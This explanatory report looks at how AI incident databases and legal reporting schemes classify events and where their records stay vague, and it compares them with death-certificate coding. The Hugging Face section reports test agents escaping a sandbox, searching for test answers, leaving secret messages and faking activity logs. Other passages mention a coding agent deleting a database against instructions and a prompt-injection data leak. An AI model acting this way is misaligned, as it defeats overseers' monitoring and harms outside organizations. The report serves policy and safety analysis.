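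More of the detail is lost in the broad headings. One of them, "Lack of capability or robustness", contains 253 incidents, a quarter of the total and nearly all of those in its domain. Its definition covers any AI system that fails to perform reliably, which could include a self-driving car that fails to detect a chain and a coding assistant that deletes a database. "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", with 193 incidents, covers plagiarism by students, blackmail, and humiliating or sexual images. The MIT taxonomy began as a way to sort risks that researchers had written about, and Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether such taxonomies can be adapted to incidents that have already happened.

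### How AI taxonomies age

Sidhu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a list of AI methods from before the transformer, which they warn would now put most incidents under "other". Real taxonomies have aged in ways that are harder to notice. CSET's instructions suggest entries for the methods behind a system, including "neural networks", "decision trees", "random forest" and "NLP/text analytics" (NLP is natural language processing, the handling of human language by computers). They don't include transformers or large language models. Annotators may use their own terms, but one who kept to the suggestions would file a modern chatbot under "neural networks" or "NLP/text analytics", not "other". The share of incidents under "other" would stay low while one heading came to cover several generations of technology.

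GMF annotators create labels as they need them instead of choosing from a fixed list, and the labels already include "Transformer". But new labels don't help classify incidents that nobody has labelled, and the current counts lean toward older technology. The most common "known" techniques are visual object detection, image segmentation and convolutional networks, and the most common goals are autonomous driving and face recognition. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose tracker includes more recent incidents, finds that the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is now making deepfake videos. A developer who used the GMF counts to decide which failures to test for would therefore focus on the kinds of incidents that were common several years ago.

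Like any new heading, a new label in an open list can also create a false trend unless someone applies it to the older incidents.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer database that explicitly records what its sources leave out. It has 487 records of events involving AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as web browsers and code editors. The events became public between 2022 and September 2026. Each record must have a source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it, and the statistics exclude 52 leads without a usable source.

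The registry requires coders to fill in fields on how the event happened, including who acted, how independently the system was working, how the event began and what the safeguards did. If the source doesn't give this information, the coder enters an explicit missing value. A source that never mentions a safeguard does not count as evidence that there was none.

Another field separates actual harm from demonstrations. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, but there was no record of harm to a customer. Other databases could count both as "incidents", although only the Replit case involved a real loss.

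Kumar and colleagues also matched their records to an outside taxonomy, OWASP's list of ten risks for AI agents. They marked 36 records as "out of scope", mostly perception and planning errors in systems that don't use generative AI. From this label, unlike a blank, readers can tell that someone considered the records and found no suitable heading. The other 451 records all have at least one OWASP code, but for 175 of them the codes came only from fixed rules, so full coverage doesn't show that the codes are correct.

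One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person, who could see those labels, then checked all 487 records. This kind of check can catch errors and omissions, but a reviewer may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen on their own. Kumar and colleagues therefore report no inter-rater agreement.

In 380 records, the agent itself took the harmful or risky action, rather than being the target of an attack or giving a person bad advice. Actual harm occurred in 124 of these, or 33%. But the coders flagged who acted as debatable in 113 records across the registry. If every debatable record with harm moved out of the group and every debatable record without harm moved in, the share would fall to 27%. The opposite moves would raise it to 42%. This range doesn't account for possible errors in other labels.

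These percentages are not failure rates, because the registry contains only events that somebody made public and doesn't record how often people used agents without trouble. The percentages also depend on who publishes. Of the 487 records, 285 are vulnerability reports and research demonstrations, and 5 of those involved actual harm. The other 202 are real-world attacks and failures without an attacker, and 179 of those involved actual harm. If security researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share of records with harm would fall even if agents were no safer.

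The same problem makes it hard to compare kinds of agent. Among generative AI systems that took the action themselves, harm occurred in 8% of the records for simple assistants and 54% of those for fully autonomous agents. This gap doesn't show that autonomy is dangerous, because vulnerability reports and demonstrations account for 76 of the 83 assistant records but only 26 of the 59 for autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted for this difference across the whole registry, the shares were 42% and 45%. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, which could influence what they collected and how they coded it.

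The extra detail is still useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents. Every test case involves an attacker, but 92 of the failures in the registry happened without one. They could not have found this gap using a database with only a general heading for agent failures.

### Poor categories or thin sources?

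The registry has large gaps with two different causes. In 113 records, the field for how the event began is marked "other" because the description fits none of the seven specific headings. The original wording is still in the record, so someone could read the descriptions and create new headings. In 390 records, or 80%, the sources don't include what the safeguards did. New headings wouldn't recover that information, or show which tools the agent had access to, which is recorded as "unknown" in all 487 records.

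In this registry, then, thin sources cause more of the loss than poor categories do. The balance may differ elsewhere, but news-based databases probably have even less technical detail than this registry, many of whose sources are security researchers and software vendors who describe how an attack worked. News reports also seldom cover safeguards that work, so readers hear about safeguards mainly when they fail.

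For the older databases, the published counts rarely separate the reasons a label is vague. CSET's "unclear" label for intent, for example, covers both insufficient and contradictory evidence. Separating the reasons would require rereading the reports behind each vague label and checking whether they contained the missing fact. The CSET charts and GMF counts suggest that news reports usually reveal a system's sector and purpose but often omit its design and the technical cause of its failure.

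Sources with little detail can also make it impossible to tell incidents apart. Paeth and colleagues describe crashes of the same car model whose reports lack any distinguishing technical detail, so investigators and journalists treat the crashes as a group. Some news stories about disinformation describe many separate acts as one long campaign. An editor can create a single record for the whole group but can't divide it into incidents with their own dates, victims and causes.

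The OECD monitor lacks some facts that were published. A detail in the fourth article about an event, or in one from the following week, doesn't reach the record. Reading more articles and updating old entries would recover it without changing the categories. The OECD also plans to accept submissions and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These could supply facts that no journalist had, at least for incidents that reach a court or regulator.

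## What do official AI incident forms ask for, and where can answers stay vague?

Public databases depend on what journalists publish, but governments can require companies to answer questions. California's law on advanced AI models lists four items for an incident report, only one of which is a yes-or-no question, while NHTSA's crash reporting scheme has dozens of fields, many with fixed lists of answers. Both require companies to report only events that meet a legal definition. An event filed under "other" is still counted, but one outside the definition may leave no official record.

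### Which duties apply in December 2026

| Scheme | Who must report | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most disruptive incidents | Postponed |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Providers | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yes |
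| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| NHTSA crash reporting | Makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | 5 days for the most severe crashes | Yes |

The EU's incident-reporting duty for high-risk AI systems covers uses such as hiring software and some medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Companies probably don't have to file these reports yet, because the duty applies only to systems that count as high-risk.

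The reporting duty for general-purpose models already applies. The Act gives little detail about what a report should contain, but the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets out the contents and deadlines.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted incident reporting laws for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

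The OECD and CSET have proposed what reports should contain, but neither can require anyone to file one.

### What a report has to contain

California's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the state's reporting mechanism to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model, meaning use by the company itself rather than its customers. The list is a minimum, so the online portal run by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) could include more questions. Members of the public can also use the portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

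The EU code has a longer list, and NHTSA's form is the most structured of the three.

| Fact | California's minimum | EU code | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | One date | Start and end, or best estimates | Date and time |
| What happened | Short statement | Chain of events | Narrative and fixed lists |
| Which system | No separate item | The model involved | Vehicle and type of automation |
| Harm | No separate item | The harm and who suffered it | Fixed list for injuries |
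| Cause | No separate item | Root cause analysis | No separate root cause analysis |
| Failed safeguards | No separate item | Part of the cause analysis | No separate item |
| Missing facts | No separate answer | Company must record what it doesn't yet know | "Unknown" answers in many fields |

The EU code's rule on missing facts is useful because it distinguishes facts the company doesn't have from facts it left out. But a company can still describe a cause in broad terms, since most of the code's items ask for free text. The code's only guidance on detail is that it should suit the severity of the incident.

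Anyone can count the answers to NHTSA's fixed lists, but a company can choose "Other, see Narrative" and then ask the agency to keep the narrative confidential, as Tesla did for its robotaxi crashes until March 2026. Even then, the public could see the date, the car's movements and the severity of any injuries. In a California report, the four required items would not make up for a vague statement in this way.

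The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) has 29 criteria, only a few of them mandatory. The criteria cover the event and its harms, the people affected, the economic sector, the data, the model and the task. A final group is a catch-all for any further information about the incident. The framework is meant to make reports from different countries comparable, but two countries could both follow it and have only the mandatory criteria in common.

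CSET's *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (2025) proposes recording the type of event, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organizations affected, and the circumstances. Unlike California's minimum, this proposal would make technical data a separate part of the report, so a reviewer could see when it was missing.

### A test case: the break-in at Hugging Face

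In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some safety filters to test how well the models could hack, but nobody had told the agents to attack another company. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI found that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

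Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. It is less clear whether any law required OpenAI to report it. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers four kinds of event (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

| Kind of event | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), causing death or injury | No |
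| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | No |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Disputed |

A catastrophe here means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, so it can exclude events that many people would call a loss of control.

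The fourth kind is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, and summaries of the law often leave it out. The California Assembly's background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. A company or official who relied on that summary would rule out the break-in as a reportable incident without considering deception.

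In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the event against each condition of the fourth kind and concluded that the law arguably didn't require a report.

The first condition is deception of the developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents might have just been using every available means to finish the task. An investigation published in late August by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research makes deception seem more likely. According to Mission Local, it found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

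The second condition is that the deception happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording seems to support them. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking within a controlled environment, which is different from deceiving OpenAI or attacking an outside company.

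The third condition, a materially higher risk of catastrophe, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena note that the financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt, far short of the mass injury or damage in the statute. They add that most improvements in AI capability raise the possible consequences of a model's actions, so it is unclear how much of an increase would count. Someone could reply that agents that can break into one company without instructions might do the same to a hospital or power plant. The law gives no test for deciding between these views.

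California officials decided that no report was due. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He testified more than two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he couldn't have considered the published evidence of faked logs. An OpenAI representative at the same hearing declined to give a legal classification because the company hadn't finished its investigation, according to CalMatters, which published a transcript.

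Arnold and Llerena argue against requiring a company to establish that an incident involved deception or greater risk before it has a duty to report, because officials often need the report to find that out. Under such a requirement, the most uncertain cases are the least likely to reach the state.

### Would other definitions have covered it?

New York's and Illinois's laws would give the same uncertain result, because Arnold and Llerena found that both states define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. A shared definition makes reports easier to compare, but an event outside it can go unreported in all three states.

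The EU result depends on which part of the rules applies. The duty for high-risk systems is not yet in force, and it would not cover an internal test of a general-purpose model. Under the Act, a serious incident must involve serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, so a break-in with limited damage may not qualify.

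The EU code is a better match. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, and specifically includes cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed the code, and one of the models involved was already available to the public. It is still somewhat unclear how the code applies to the other model, which OpenAI had not released, and how serious a breach has to be. But deciding whether a cyberattack took place is much easier than deciding whether a model showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

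A break-in would be easiest to record under the broader frameworks. The OECD's definition of an incident includes harm to property, and a break-in without such harm could still count as a hazard. CSET's proposal includes near misses. Under either, someone could record the break-in first and decide how serious it was later. NHTSA's scheme covers only vehicles.

### What California's report could have left out

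Even if OpenAI had been required to report the break-in to California, it could have met the four statutory requirements with very little information. A hypothetical report might read:

- **Date:** July 9, 2026.
- **Reason it qualifies:** A model deceived its developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk.
- **Statement:** During an internal test, AI agents gained unauthorized access to another company's systems.
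- **Internal use:** Yes.

All of this could be accurate, but the state would learn less from it than from OpenAI's public statement. A single date also poorly describes an event that lasted several days. The Assembly's background paper dates the agents' activity on the open internet to July 9 through July 13, and Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. An analyst who saw only "July 9" couldn't tell whether the company had missed earlier warnings.

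Arnold and Llerena list questions that a useful report would answer. They ask how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how the agents' safeguards differed from those in public products. They also ask how long the company took to detect and stop the break-in and whether it had seen similar events. The answers would change what people should learn from the case. For example, better isolation might fix the problem at other laboratories if the environment was badly secured, but if it was well secured, the same isolation might fail elsewhere.

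Some answers would fit in structured fields. "When did the company first detect unusual activity?" needs a date, and "Was any model involved unavailable to the public?" needs a yes, a no or an explicit "unknown". The question about the strength of the test environment needs a narrative answer, because "weak" and "strong" could mean different things to different companies.

### Events without a report

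The public learned a good deal about the break-in because OpenAI chose to publish an account and let outside investigators in. Mission Local reports that the investigators examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13 and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. They could therefore report much more about the agents than about the company's own failures.

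After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had entered outside organizations' systems, according to the Assembly's background paper. This suggests that companies may overlook incidents until they learn of a similar one. Mission Local also describes unauthorized access by Meta's models and an earlier incident in which OpenAI agents took over a German website. California's law didn't cover any of these cases either.

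An Anthropic representative told the August hearing that one of the models in the company's incidents was not a frontier model. An incident can therefore fall outside the law, however harmful it is, because too little computing power went into the model. The representative suggested reconsidering that threshold because less capable models can now also do dangerous things.

Unreported events are harder to study than vague reports. An analyst can at least calculate an upper limit on how many reports under "other" belong to a particular type. If companies don't report events outside a definition, the analyst can't calculate a limit because the number of missing events is unknown. KQED similarly notes that nobody in government knows how often models have escaped control during development at companies that chose not to disclose such escapes.

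California also hasn't published any official figures yet on the incidents that do qualify. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual anonymized reports by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. A low count in the first annual report could mean that few qualifying incidents occurred, that companies interpreted the definition narrowly, or that they failed to report.

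Anonymizing the reports may remove more detail. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a precise description of an unusual event could identify the company involved. The office may have to choose between using a broad category and revealing the company's identity. It could reduce this problem by publishing separate totals for simple facts, such as internal use or delayed detection, but only if it collects those facts consistently.

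### What NHTSA's longer experience suggests

NHTSA's order has required crash reports since 2021, so it is a useful comparison for the newer AI laws. Its main advantage is that most of its triggers are facts a company can check, such as whether the automation was on shortly before the crash. The company doesn't have to decide whether the software was at fault or whether the crash shows that future vehicles will be more dangerous.

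This approach brings in some events that turn out to be unimportant. A scooter rider bumping into a stationary Tesla is probably weak evidence about the quality of the car's driving software, but the report lets readers judge that. A crash that looks minor at first can also become important when another car makes the same mistake, as with Tesla's two collisions with metal chains.

A comparable trigger for AI agents could be a model accessing an outside organization's system without permission. The Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's three cases and the German website incident would all apparently meet it. Companies might still disagree about what counts as permission, but they wouldn't have to prove deception or estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

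A wider definition would capture the events California is missing, but it wouldn't make the accounts less vague. Tesla's report on the trailer hitch crash was vague even though it was filed under a broad trigger.

### Proposed changes

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Mission Local that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in.

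In November, the governor released recommendations that include expanding incident reporting and requiring independent safety testing (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, so they don't change what companies must report in December. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also conclude that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They treat how officials sort and prioritize reports as a separate design choice, which will matter more if a broader definition produces many more reports.

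LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California has sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards led to it. A lawsuit may uncover facts that a four-item report would not, such as what the company knew in May. But courts work slowly and examine only the cases that someone brings, so they can't replace routine reporting.

The main argument against a broader reporting duty is that more reports would take up companies' time during an emergency and could make serious cases harder to spot among minor ones. Companies may also worry about exposing trade secrets or creating evidence for lawsuits. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

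Arnold and Llerena propose matching the work a report requires to the kind of event. A brief report takes little work, so the law can require one for a wide range of events and save detailed reports for a narrower group. California currently combines a narrow definition of reportable events with a brief report. Arnold and Llerena would also let officials investigate events and change the list of reportable ones, since a type of failure that is surprising today may be well understood in a few years.

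For urgent cases, they suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident. This would let a company write "cause unknown" on the first day instead of guessing. However, the second report needs its own deadline, and the company needs to be required to look for the missing facts, which NHTSA does not require for its updates. The EU code includes both requirements. Companies must investigate the cause, send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

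## What has medicine learned from vague diagnosis and cause-of-death codes?

Doctors and hospital coders were sorting deaths and illnesses under fixed headings long before companies began reporting AI incidents. Researchers have measured how often those entries are vague, and several countries have tried to make them more specific. The evidence is best for death certificates, where training and electronic forms seem to have reduced vague entries but have not come close to eliminating them. The evidence on billing rules is much thinner.

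### Separate codes for "other" and "unspecified"

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) often has separate codes for "other specified" and "unspecified" conditions. *Unacceptable Principal Diagnosis Codes* reproduces the codes below from the US version. They describe infections that resist beta-lactams, the group of antibiotics that includes penicillin.

| Code | Resistance to | What the record contains |
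|---|---|---|
| Z16.10 | Unspecified beta-lactam antibiotics | Only that the infection resists some drug in the group |
| Z16.11 | Penicillins | The type of drug |
| Z16.12 | Extended spectrum beta-lactamase (ESBL) resistance | The enzyme that breaks the drugs down |
| Z16.13 | Carbapenem | The type of drug |
| Z16.19 | Other specified beta-lactam antibiotics | The name of a drug that has no code of its own |

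A rise in Z16.10 would therefore point to thin records, and a rise in Z16.19 to a gap in the list.

The ICD doesn't always separate "other specified" from "unspecified" cases. Under the CDC guidelines, an "other specified" code can cover both in categories that have no "unspecified" code. Some terms also have a default code, which is either the unspecified code or the code for the condition most commonly associated with the term. For example, a coder assigns the default when the record contains only "appendicitis", with no mention of acute or chronic. When the default is the most common condition, the code adds a detail that isn't in the record.

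New codes can keep "other" and "unspecified" separate from the start. In October 2026 the US list gained a code for the inherited form of dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease in which the heart is enlarged and weak. RapidClaims' *New ICD-10-CM codes for FY2027* shows that "other" and "unspecified" codes for the same disease were added at the same time, so a coder whose record lacks detail can choose "unspecified" instead of guessing.

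### Garbage codes

A death certificate can list several conditions, but official statistics usually count only the underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. If a child catches pneumonia, gets no proper treatment and dies of sepsis, the underlying cause is pneumonia.

Researchers use the term "garbage code" for an entry that can't serve as the underlying cause. Naghavi, Makela and colleagues (2010), in *Algorithms for enhancing public health utility of national causes-of-death data*, drew on records of 743 million deaths in 145 countries to develop a way of handling them. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which estimates causes of death worldwide, has refined the approach since then. Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Public health utility of cause of death data*, describe several types of garbage code:

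- impossible causes of death, such as senility
- symptoms, such as back pain
- causes that are too vague, such as cancer at an ill-defined site
- later steps in the chain, such as heart failure or sepsis

A doctor who records heart failure as the cause of death may be right that the patient had it, but the entry doesn't show what damaged the heart. AI incident reports can have the same defect. If a company enters "The agent deleted the database" as the root cause, the entry is specific, but it only repeats what happened without explaining why.

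The GBD also grades garbage codes by how much they leave open.

| Class | What the true cause could be | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost anything, including an infection, a chronic disease or an injury | Sepsis |
| 2 | Anything within one of those broad groups | Unspecified accidental injury |
| 3 | Anything within one family of diseases | Cancer at an ill-defined site |
| 4 | A subtype of one disease | Unspecified stroke |

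Classes 1 and 2 are "major" garbage codes because they can mislead a government about which broad kinds of disease are killing people. Coding a death as an unspecified stroke does less harm because the death still counts toward strokes. The grading avoids one weakness of the residual share, which counts all vague answers equally. An AI database could similarly separate "some harm occurred" from "privacy leak, type unknown".

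Major garbage codes made up 16.9% of the death records that Johnson and colleagues examined for 1980 to 2019. The yearly share stayed between 13.5% and 18.4%, so four decades of work on death statistics produced no large improvement overall, although changes in which countries supplied data may hide some progress. The share varied much more between places, from 3.7% in the best location to 67.3% in the worst in 2015. Within Brazil, it ranged from 8.5% in Espírito Santo to 29.5% in Bahia.

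Poorer countries tend to have higher shares of garbage codes, sometimes because they lack equipment. A doctor usually needs a CT scanner, for example, to tell a stroke caused by a clot from one caused by bleeding. But national wealth doesn't explain all the differences between countries. *The impact of transition from paper to electronic death records* (Forthun, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2026) reports garbage codes of any class on 22.6% of Norwegian death records from 2018 to 2023. Denmark and Sweden have similar levels, while Finland, which also has universal public health care, has only about 10%.

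A few codes often make up a large share of vague entries. In Tanzania in 2018, according to *Improving quality of medical certification of causes of death in health facilities*, high blood pressure, heart failure and "other ill-defined and unspecified causes" accounted for almost half of the unusable entries in health facilities' data. In Norway, five codes accounted for more than a third. Efforts to reduce vague entries can therefore start with advice about a few codes.

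### How redistribution works

The GBD doesn't discard deaths with garbage codes or leave them under "unknown". It moves them to plausible underlying causes, a process called redistribution. The steps are roughly as follows:

1. Group garbage codes that are medically related.
2. List the underlying causes that could plausibly lie behind each group.
3. Estimate what share of the deaths belongs to each cause, separately by age group, sex, place and year.
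4. Add the deaths to those causes in these proportions.

For sepsis, the estimates come from death certificates that list the whole chain of events. As an invented example, suppose a country has 620 deaths with only "sepsis" as the cause, and that pneumonia, diabetes and road injuries are the only plausible underlying causes.

| | Pneumonia | Diabetes | Road injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated deaths from this cause | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
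| Share of these deaths that involve sepsis | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Deaths that involve sepsis | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| Sepsis-coded deaths to add | 400 | 200 | 20 |
| Deaths to add under the simpler method | 177 | 354 | 89 |

Pneumonia accounts for 200 of the 310 deaths that involve sepsis, or about 65%, so it receives 400 of the 620. The simpler method, proportional redistribution, doesn't use the certificates' chains. It divides the 620 deaths in the same ratio as the estimated deaths in the top row, which assigns most of them to diabetes. Both methods produce tables with no vaguely coded deaths left, and a reader who saw only the result couldn't tell which method the analyst had used.

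Proportional redistribution assumes that doctors are equally likely to use a garbage code whatever the true cause of death. Johnson and colleagues call this a strong assumption, yet the GBD relies on it for 39.6% of garbage-coded deaths. Another method, which the GBD uses for unspecified strokes, compares places and years with different amounts of garbage coding to see which specific causes rise as the vague code falls. This method allows the vaguely coded deaths to have a different mix of causes from the rest, but it assumes that the specific causes rise because coding improved, not because disease changed.

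The method based on full certificates needs data that few countries supply, so a model has to extend the patterns to everywhere else, often using a single index of health care quality. The method is also partly circular because it relies on the previous GBD round's estimate of deaths from each cause. If that estimate had put pneumonia deaths at 1,500 instead of 1,000, the method would have assigned about 454 of the sepsis deaths to pneumonia instead of 400, and the next round would have started with a figure that was still too high.

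These choices can change the results a great deal. *Improving the usefulness of US mortality data* compares its own model with an earlier one that assigned all heart failure deaths among men over 50 in rich countries to ischemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply. The paper's own model apparently assigned only 25% of them to that cause. The results may also be hard for outsiders to check. *Estimating cause-specific mortality in Madagascar* reports that most of the code for the 2016 round was public, but the full list of causes to which each garbage code could be reassigned was not.

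Leaving deaths under vague codes would also be misleading. In US data for 2015, opioid use disorders ranked 141st among causes of death before redistribution and 16th afterwards. In France, redistribution raised the number of deaths attributed to falls from 7,590 to 18,247. Some of the changes in Johnson and colleagues' rankings also reflect corrections for misdiagnosis, such as deaths wrongly attributed to dementia. Even if the new totals are right, they don't show which people died of an opioid overdose or a fall.

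### Do training and electronic certificates help?

Doctors often certify deaths inaccurately despite their medical training. *Death Certification*, a teaching guide, cites a study in which only 23% of 4,800 doctors in specialist training completed an example certificate accurately. Audits of real certificates found the wrong underlying cause in 23% to 60% of them. Many of those wrong causes are presumably specific, so counting garbage codes would not detect them.

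*Effectiveness of training interventions to improve quality of medical certification* reviews attempts to train doctors to certify causes of death better. The table shows two of its studies beside figures from Norway, which began replacing paper certificates with electronic ones in 2018.

| Change | Certificates compared | Vague before or on paper | Vague after or electronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in Myanmar | 595 before, 600 after | 44.5% | 32.7% |
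| Training in another study | 975 before, 959 after | 28.6% | 15.5% |
| Electronic form in Norway | About 112,000 paper, 136,000 electronic | 25.6% | 20.1% |

The training studies count ill-defined underlying causes, while the Norwegian study uses the GBD's longer list of garbage codes, so their levels in the table aren't comparable. The drops after training are large, but each study compares only one batch of certificates from before the course with one from after it. Other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the drops, and the studies don't show whether the improvement lasted. After training, doctors in Myanmar still gave an ill-defined cause on almost a third of certificates.

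Forthun and colleagues provide better evidence on whether an improvement lasts, because they examined nearly every death in Norway over six years. When a doctor types a diagnosis into the electronic death certificate, a menu lists matching causes and codes. Since 2020, the certificate has also prompted doctors for more detail if they enter only an ill-defined cause. After adjustment for age, sex and place of death, electronic certificates were 21% less likely than paper ones to have a garbage code. The gap stayed about the same from year to year, although vague entries rose slightly on electronic certificates in 2022 and 2023.

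Two codes account for roughly two-thirds of the improvement seen with electronic certificates. Pneumonia with no organism named appeared on about 3.2% of paper certificates and 0.7% of electronic ones, and unspecified stroke on about 2.1% and 0.9%. Both codes are in class 4, the least serious class of garbage code. The share of all deaths given major garbage codes barely changed, from 14.2% in 2018 to 13.7% in 2023. Some of the pneumonia deaths also seem to have moved to "unspecified bacterial pneumonia", which is more specific but still a garbage code.

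It is hard to know how much of this the form itself caused. Norway ran courses for doctors at the same time, and the pandemic both sped up the switch and drew attention to respiratory infections. The institutions that switched first may also have been the most careful. Forthun and colleagues add that more specific coding isn't necessarily more correct. Menus could make specific but wrong codes more common. *The effect of transitioning to ICD-10-CM on acute injury surveillance* found fewer nonspecific injury diagnoses in US military clinics under the longer code list, but it warns that software makes it easy for a busy clinician to pick the first option that is "close enough".

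Training and menus may address different errors. Johnson and colleagues report that training programs in several countries reduced garbage codes in classes 1 to 3, where the usual mistake is misunderstanding what an underlying cause is. A menu can prompt doctors to name the type of stroke, but it doesn't teach them that heart failure has an underlying cause of its own. In Norway, heart failure fell only from about 2.9% of paper certificates to 2.4% of electronic ones.

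In Norway, use of the code "ill-defined and unknown cause of mortality" rose while the number of deaths with no certificate or no recorded cause fell. Forthun and colleagues suggest that some deaths that would once have had no medical record now have one that lists the cause as unknown, which may be an improvement. The "unknown" count in an AI incident database could rise in the same way if the database started to require an answer.

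### What happens when someone investigates?

In Finland, medical examiners review every death certificate and, if the cause is uninformative, return it to the doctor with written instructions. Doctors can also phone for advice. Norway's registry, by contrast, asked for more information about 2.9% of deaths. The Finnish system is a plausible reason for the country's low share of garbage codes, but Finland also performs many more forensic autopsies on unexplained deaths, and comparing countries can't show how much each practice contributes.

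Brazil registers more than 95% of deaths, according to estimates for 2000 to 2010 in *Changes in the quality of cause-of-death statistics in Brazil*, so the main problem with its death records has been poorly recorded causes rather than missing deaths. Since 2006, the health ministry has encouraged local health services to investigate deaths with ill-defined causes. *Cause-specific mortality for 249 causes in Brazil and states during 1990–2015* describes how they check medical records, link databases and use autopsy results. They may also carry out a verbal autopsy, in which someone interviews people who knew the dead person about the symptoms and a doctor then decides on a cause.

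The share of ill-defined deaths fell notably after 2006, which is consistent with the investigations having worked. But it remained fairly high and varied widely between states, and the national trend has no comparison group. The evidence for the method itself is somewhat stronger. *Validation of physician certified verbal autopsy using conventional autopsy* compared verbal autopsies with conventional ones in a Brazilian metropolitan area and found them effective, with some disagreement over causes such as diabetes and pneumonia. Unlike redistribution, an investigation adds new facts about a particular death.

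### Medicare's edit against unspecified codes

Billing gives hospitals a financial reason to record specific diagnoses. Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays hospitals more for patients with certain complications or other illnesses. In 2021 it proposed to stop counting 3,490 "unspecified" codes toward these higher payments where a code for the exact part of the body existed. Those codes made up 4.8% of all diagnosis codes, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Summary of Hospital Inpatient PPS Final Rule for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021). After hospitals asked for more time, Medicare left the payments unchanged and adopted an automatic check instead.

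The check, or "edit", has applied to patients discharged since April 1, 2022. CMS's *April 2022 Update to the Java Medicare Code Editor (MCE)* (2021), a notice from the agency that runs Medicare, explains how it works. If a hospital submits one of the listed codes, it has to look for a more specific one in the patient's record. In practice, the missing detail is whether the condition was on the left, the right or both sides. If the hospital can't find out, it must enter one of two remarks, or Medicare returns the claim:

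- "UNABLE TO DET LAT 1" means that nobody can supply the side from the available records.
- "UNABLE TO DET LAT 2" means that the doctor can't determine the side because of the nature of the condition.

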